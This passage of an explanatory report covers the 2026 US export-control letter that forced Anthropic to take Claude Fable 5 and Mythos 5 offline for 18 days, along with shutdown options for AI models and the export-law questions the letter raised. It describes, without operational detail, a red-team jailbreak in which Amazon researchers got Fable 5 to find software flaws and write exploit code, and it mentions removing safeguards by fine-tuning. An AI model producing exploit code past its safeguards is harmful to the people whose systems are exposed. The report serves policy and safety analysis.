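# Government power to shut down deployed AI models, and how developers and regulators communicate about risk

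## What it means to shut down a deployed AI model

A deployed AI model is one that people outside its development team can use, through an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests, or by downloading its files. Shutting it down means ending some or all of that use. Developers do this routinely when they retire old versions. A government may also want to stop a model that it thinks endangers security, privacy or public safety. It then needs legal authority, a company able to comply, and a point in the system where cutting off access will have the intended effect.

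In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an export-control letter barring foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described them as the first export controls the government had enforced on access to an AI model.

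### How a request reaches a model

People use a hosted model through an app such as Claude.ai or through company software that calls the API. Either way, they use an account that reveals little about them. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that access requires an email address, an IP address and a registration form. The form does not ask for nationality, and users can easily disguise their location with a commercial VPN.

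The request then travels to a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that resells the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through its own Bedrock service and through Anthropic's Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Virtualization Review (2026) reported that Microsoft's Azure cloud runs the Claude models offered on Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, while Anthropic processes the data and guarantees the level of service.

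Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. The two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model and differ mainly in these safeguards. Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

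A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much blocked behaviour they unlock. A minor one gets an answer from inside the safety margin, where harm is unlikely. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, a regulator who hears that someone has jailbroken a model learns very little without knowing which kind of jailbreak it was.

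The weights are the last part of the chain. They are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output, and they are stored as ordinary computer files. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* shows them split into 96 numbered files, most around 17 gigabytes. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the weights of a model hosted behind an API stay on the server, and customers receive only the answers.

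Access can be cut at each of these points. The maker of an app can close it, though the model goes on serving other apps. The developer can cancel an account, shut the API or tighten a classifier. A cloud company can drop the model from its own catalogue, but not from a rival's. Whoever holds the weights can stop running them, and the owners of the chips can decline to rent them out. In November 2026, the US government issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules apply to computing power, not to any particular model. Cuts made close to the user can be very precise, but a determined person can get around them by opening another account. It is much harder to evade a cut made close to the weights, which stops everybody at once.

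### The kinds of intervention

The word "shutdown" covers several different acts, which vary in whether anyone can undo them and in who bears the cost.

| Intervention | What it does | Can it be reversed? | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Postpones the first outside access | Yes, by releasing the model | People waiting for the model |
| Restricting who may use it | Closes the model to some users | Yes, for a hosted model | Everyone outside the permitted group |
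| Disabling one capability | Blocks one kind of task | Usually, by changing a classifier | Anyone with that task, harmless or not |
| Suspension | Stops access for the time being | Yes, by definition | Every user within its scope |
| Withdrawal | Ends further supply | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights | New customers; for a hosted model, existing ones too |
| Recall | Ends supply and tries to retrieve or disable what users already have | Yes, if someone still holds the weights | Everyone who has the model |
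| Order to delete the weights | Destroys the copies that the recipient holds | No, unless another copy survives | The developer as well as its users |

Delaying a model's release disrupts users the least, since nobody has built anything on it yet. According to the R Street Institute, in 2026 the US president replaced a planned 90-day review of frontier models' cybersecurity before release with a 30-day one, in an executive order that rules out compulsory licensing.

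Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos 5 from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also limited access when he allowed the model back for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Disabling a capability is narrower than restricting users, but it is hard to target precisely. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one reported technique for getting Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

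O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, drew up a comparable scale for models behind an API. It runs from restricting particular users, through capping how often they may send requests and limiting features or uses, to full shutdown. They wanted a scale because customers come to depend on a model, more so as they adopt it for sensitive work, and then customers, shareholders and possibly regulators push the developer to leave it running. A developer with a small step available is more likely to take it early, as a precaution. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that shutdown hinders science, because researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has switched off.

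Suspension and withdrawal look the same to a user facing an error message. They differ in whether the developer means to restore the model and, in practice, in how much notice it gives. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest date for ordinary retirement, with a legacy period of at least six months, which gives customers time to move their work elsewhere. The June suspension was reversible, but it came without warning on a Friday evening, three days after launch, and software that depended on the model would have stopped working.

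The term "recall" comes from industries such as cars and medicines, in which the maker tries to get a product back from customers. O'Brien and colleagues trace its use for AI to a 2023 US Senate hearing, at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to recall dangerous models from the market. Recalling a purely hosted model is the same as withdrawing it, since customers have no copy to return. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", but it carried out a suspension.

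An order to delete the weights goes further than any of these, and it is harder to carry out than it sounds because every copy must be deleted, including backups and copies on cloud companies' machines. Even then, a developer that kept its data and methods could train a near equivalent if it were willing to pay for the computing again and no order forbade it.

### Hosted copies and downloaded copies

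Fable 5 was sold through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own services, so several companies controlled access to it. The Commerce letter went to Anthropic, which then had to get the cloud companies to act. In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The notice is timestamped about four hours after the letter arrived. The return was also staggered. Anthropic gave 1 July as the date for its own services, but promised access through the three clouds only "as quickly as possible". A model can therefore be suspended at one host while still running at another, and the shutdown is complete only when every host has complied. If one of the cloud companies had refused, Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract with that company, or the government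 would have had to issue a second order.

Companies cannot fully shut down an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and keep a copy. In early November 2026, Moonshot put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company had already offered the model through its own apps and API. Suppose a government had decided a week later that the model was too dangerous to use. With jurisdiction over both companies, it could have made Moonshot close the apps and the API and made Hugging Face take down the files, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have had their copies.

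A copy of a model's published weights is identical to the original and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't shut it down remotely. The developer also doesn't know who has copies. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that developers who publish weights can neither rescind access nor see what users do, and that people who have downloaded the files can keep sharing them after a hosting site removes them. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and distribute the altered version. The people who hold copies live under many legal systems, and a government's order binds only those it can reach. The Hugging Face listing for *Kimi K2.5*, an earlier Moonshot AI model, shows 5.35 million downloads. Many of those may be repeats, but a model can be redistributed from a single remaining copy.

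Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such releases irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta and many other companies also signed, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. The June case lends the second argument some support, since a letter to a developer cannot cut off a customer who runs downloaded weights.

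Orders can still reduce use, even when they cannot retrieve copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for a laptop, so most people will probably use it through a hosting company, which a government can find and instruct. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States does not control all of them. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its own Ascend systems. Officials in Washington reportedly revived the idea of banning Chinese models in July 2026, but Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

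The reliable time to intervene is therefore before a developer releases a model's weights. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, and the company says it reduced the model's hacking skills, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If the reduction proves too small, Moonshot cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

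### Internal models, and orders that name only some users

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems a company reserves for its own use to full public release. At the private end, it is less clear what counts as "deployed". A model that only its builders can run is not deployed, and an order to stop it amounts to a delay or a halt in research. Once engineers elsewhere in the company rely on the model for their daily work, suspending it affects users, though all of them are employees. Customers would not notice the suspension, and the government might not know the model existed in the first place.

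The Commerce letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights alone, which would hardly affect ordinary customers, could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

By Anthropic's account, the directive required it to exclude foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. It was legally a restriction on who may use a model, although it had the effect of a suspension. That legal content matters for judging whether the department had the power to issue the order, even though every user lost service. Everyone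 lost access because of the order's terms combined with how little the company knew about its users. If Anthropic had sold Fable 5 only to a few hundred firms with vetted staff, the same order might have left most of them connected.

### Orders, requests and refusals to buy

An order legally binds the company, which must comply or face penalties but can challenge the order in court. The June letter was an order. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

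A company has no duty to comply with a request, but a request from an official who could issue an order the next day carries some of the order's force. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak of Fable 5 or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Rozenshtein presents that account alongside Anthropic's position that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. Had Anthropic agreed to pull the model, users would still have lost it, but a court would have had no directive to review.

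When a government stops buying a model, everyone else can still use it. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. The order applied only to the government's own staff, so private customers kept their access. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that it had never before applied to an American company and that Anthropic is fighting in court. This goes further than declining to buy, because an official warning may lead other buyers to drop the product too. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with the company. A government can generally choose its own suppliers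 within procurement law, but it needs a separate legal power to make a company cut off other users.

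## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration and Anthropic were already in dispute over Mythos, at first about who could use it. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in early April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and the company thought it too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and some 40 more US software companies that Anthropic added in consultation with security agencies.

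By mid-April the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, was also using Mythos, according to two sources cited in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the same time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

Foreign companies and governments also wanted access. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post reported, in a story that several outlets relayed, that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to Gizmodo's version, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the extra organisations already had access when Anthropic disclosed them. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* adds that Anthropic took several days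 to supply their names, and that officials began looking at export controls during the delay. The Post relied on anonymous officials, and Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the paper.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 new institutions in 15 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. US officials suspected it of ties to China, which it denied, and the White House asked Anthropic to end the company's access. Sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) said that Anthropic did so immediately and that the government did not threaten export controls at the time. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic directly with export controls,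 contradicting WIRED's sources.

Either way, the episode somewhat reduced trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, wrote that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the administration and the UK's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable beforehand. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said it had received explicit approval. An administration official answered that the company knew a jailbreak could happen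 and released the model anyway. Other officials accused it of failing to "honor" the president's 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Reviews under that order are voluntary, so the government had no formal approval to give or refuse.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable's safeguards. Its researchers found prompts that got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy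 spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, and it makes the warning look almost accidental. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, noted that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests themselves. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them.

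The administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, and a White House official told Politico that officials then felt they had "proof". A US official later said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had also run its own tests. Neither official was named, and neither explained what the NSA or the testers had found beyond what Amazon had reported.

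On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent, who joined remotely, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met with other senior officials to discuss the matter. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials told Politico that he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that the request came around noon, that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

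Over three calls, Amodei spoke with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, joined some of the calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded and urged him to take the model down voluntarily. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

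Lutnick also warned Amodei, at President Trump's direction, that a letter imposing export controls was coming, according to the US official who spoke to Axios after the models had returned.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern Time. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement would last until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

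Amodei called Lutnick back that night. The letter only restricted access by foreign nationals, but according to the same US official, Amodei had realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10pm. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding in a public statement that evening.

### Where the accounts of 12 June conflict

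The letter, which reporters saw, and the statement Anthropic published the same night establish what the government ordered and when. Almost everything known about the calls comes from anonymous sources, most of whom had an interest in defending one side.

| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side | What the claims rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue, and officials never asked it to work with them | A public post by David Sacks; anonymous sources on both sides |
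| How long it had | Officials pleaded for hours | 90 minutes, from a call at 1pm | Anonymous sources on both sides |
| What evidence it saw | The government had "proof" | The government gave only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics | An anonymous official; Anthropic's statement; the letter |
| Whether Chinese access was a reason | Partly, according to one source | Officials did not raise it in the talks about the jailbreak | An anonymous source; an Anthropic spokesperson |

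Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the charge of refusal on the record. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of his post on X. He began with the qualification that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what "I believe to be true". Politico's list of the officials on the calls does not include him. His account therefore appears to be second-hand.

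The two sides' accounts of the withdrawal request are closer than they sound. A senior White House official told Politico that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. People close to Anthropic say the government gave it a deadline for taking the models down. The models were still up when the letter came, so Anthropic had not complied with the administration's request before the order. Whether that was a refusal depends on whether it was reasonable to ask for more information in the circumstances.

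The two sides disagree more sharply about whether Anthropic was willing to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve anything. Amodei could easily have unintentionally given officials the impression that Anthropic would not act, since he spent the calls arguing that the bypass was minor.

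The two sides disagree about the 90 minutes partly because they were counting different things. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. That deadline would have expired at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the letter came, so there was time for both a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of calls. Some of the administration's descriptions are still hard to reconcile with the timeline. One official spoke of talks lasting for hours "early Friday", but the first request for Amodei came around noon, so the description doesn't match unless officials had been talking to someone else at the company. Politico's opening sentence describes a 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic, but 24 hours before the letter, Jassy's warning was only just reaching the government.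 The two sides also dispute the tone of the calls. A senior White House official said that the administration had been "begging them for hours to work with us", while a person close to Anthropic said there was never any begging, or even asking.

Anthropic's complaint about evidence has better support, at least for the letter. Bloomberg read a copy, and its account matches the company's claim that Lutnick gave no specifics. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It may have got the report from Amazon, which had contacted it directly. Anthropic could therefore examine the jailbreak, but it did not know whether the government had other grounds for the directive.

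The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan noted that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China. If the suspicion did play a part, Amodei addressed only some of the government's concerns that afternoon.

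### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington by Sunday 14 June, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place and no clear next step, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said the government wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many AI security experts think are impossible.

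On 17 June Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The next day Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and set up a joint framework for judging how serious future jailbreaks are.

The fullest account of what happened in between comes from the US official who spoke to Axios in early July. The official said Anthropic's engineers came to prove that they had already solved the problem and that only fine-tuning remained. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, told them the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old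 and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have admired the safeguards and still wanted this gap closed, but the official makes the original fix sound inadequate, while Anthropic makes it sound like extra caution.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times to Lutnick and Cairncross over the first weekend and took a larger part in the talks as they became more technical. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role in the Commerce talks, which helped to reduce friction. A source told Axios that there was never a moment when Amodei stepped back and someone else replaced him. The source said Brown was useful because he had the expertise to go line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress.

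### The return of the models

Lutnick sent his next letter on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

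This reopening was limited. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in June, and Anthropic described the approved group as a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos returned first even though Fable had the stronger safeguards. Mythos was going to organisations the government had approved by name, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

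On Tuesday 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services on 1 July, so the public was without the model for slightly longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

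Mythos 5 came back more slowly than Fable 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations. The company no longer needed a licence to supply its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, but it continued to consult the government before doing so.

### Reactions

Anthropic apologised to its customers in the statement announcing the shutdown. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, Nolan reported. In South Korea, the order halted the work of Glasswing members, including Samsung Electronics and a government internet security agency. The South Korean government said it was assessing the situation.

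European politicians mostly saw the suspension as a warning about depending on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". Tom Tugendhat, a former UK security minister, also saw a threat to sovereignty, but he criticized Britain too, for putting AI safety regulation ahead of building its own capacity. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' overall response as mixed.

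The most organised opposition came from security professionals. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. More than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They thought the finding too minor to justify the order, and asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Their other recommendations included democratic rule-making and enforcement that gives a company "appropriate time" to fix a problem (Defense One, 2026). On 12 June Anthropic had less than a day, even by the administration's account.

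A congressional letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called the order a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the wider AI industry. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a preview for government-approved partners. It did so at the administration's request, without any export-control letter, and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

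## Whether giving access to a model counts as an export

The June letter could lawfully cut off Anthropic's customers only if letting someone use a hosted model can count as exporting it, which is far from obvious. A person who types a question into Claude gets text back, but the model stays on a server. Export-control law developed around shipments of goods and transfers of files, and for years the Commerce Department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export.

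### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes US controls on "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The act gives the president broad power over such exports. The Commerce Department exercises most of that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unlike the statutes before it, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

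BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it to see which destinations require a licence. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who might use it or for what purpose. To act quickly, it can send a single company a private letter, called an is-informed letter. The company then needs a licence for the exports described in the letter, but its competitors do not.

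Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. A public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter was much broader. In it, Lutnick restricted two products for anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and for any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

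A licence requirement is not formally a ban, since the exporter can apply for permission. But the copy Bloomberg saw called for an "individually-validated license", which means BIS approves specific transactions one application at a time. A company that ships machines to twenty factories can work that way, but a company that offers a chatbot to anyone with an email address can't.

Under the 2018 act, the penalties Lutnick threatened include criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Code also makes it unlawful to aid or cause someone else's violation. A cloud company that knew about the letter and kept serving the models to foreign users might therefore have been liable too, even though Lutnick had not written to it.

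### The government's argument

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

Under export regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that officials saw such a risk with the two models. He did not explain what a foreign intelligence service would do with them.

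The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act. It tells the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Neither provision explains how a conversation with a chatbot becomes an export. The Commerce Department did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct its reasoning. The argument would have to run roughly as follows:

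1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the department can control.
2. Letting a foreign person use a model releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person is an export.
4. The danger from these exports is of the kind that the cited provisions cover.
5. The department can require a licence by letter, without any public process beforehand.

If any of these claims is false, the order fails, at least as it applied to ordinary customers.

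### Whether a model is controlled technology

The case for treating a model as technology starts with the statute, which defines technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. An item can be a piece of software. A model's weights are information, and nobody can run the model without them.

BIS had already taken this view of weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list as entry 4E091. The "E" means the entry covers technology rather than software, which is marked "D".

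In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would stop enforcing the rule, though commentators often say that it rescinded it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a month later. He did not invoke it, which is understandable, since his department had called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". He also did not strictly need it, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the list.

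But the letter covered the *models* themselves. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations also define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, such as the drawings of a guidance system needed to make a missile. Lutnick did not identify any item that people need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use. The regulations do list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so it almost certainly did not mean chatbots.

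The department could have fixed this by limiting its letter to the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export-control law. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so such a letter would have left Fable 5 online.

### What a user receives

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release of technology as either a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. In both cases, the foreign person must actually see or receive the technology or source code.

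The government's best evidence that chatbot users receive something of the model is distillation. A rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities this way, and the department could cite those warnings against the company. Officials may have had distillation in mind in June. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, connected it to the single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

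Distillation is a real problem, but it supports a much narrower order. To distill a model, a rival needs a vast number of its answers, and the result is an imitation rather than a copy. A customer in Lyon who asks ten questions a day has not received the model in any useful sense. If the department's concern were distillation, it could have asked Anthropic to limit bulk use or to cut off accounts that seemed to be collecting data.

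Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares distilling a model to recovering source code from object code. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions for the machine. Someone with the object code can sometimes work backwards to the source code, though this is slow and difficult. BIS nevertheless leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The article argues that if the chance of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release either.

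This is a good argument, but the exclusion covers only people inside the United States. Sending object code out of the country is still an export. The comparison is therefore stronger for a foreign user in Boston than for one in Berlin, where the case has to rest on the simpler point that Anthropic did not send the model anywhere.

BIS's own past statements are a bigger problem for the government. In a 2016 rule, it said that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of computing power and software as outside the export rules. Under this position, as the law firm Wiley summarises it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, so long as they could not download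 it and did not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. This fairly describes how Anthropic sold Fable 5. The three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, and companies had relied on them widely.

An agency can change how it interprets its regulations, but courts usually expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. In Mayer Brown's reading, Lutnick simply assumed in his letter that the authority already existed.

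### Whether the answers are technology

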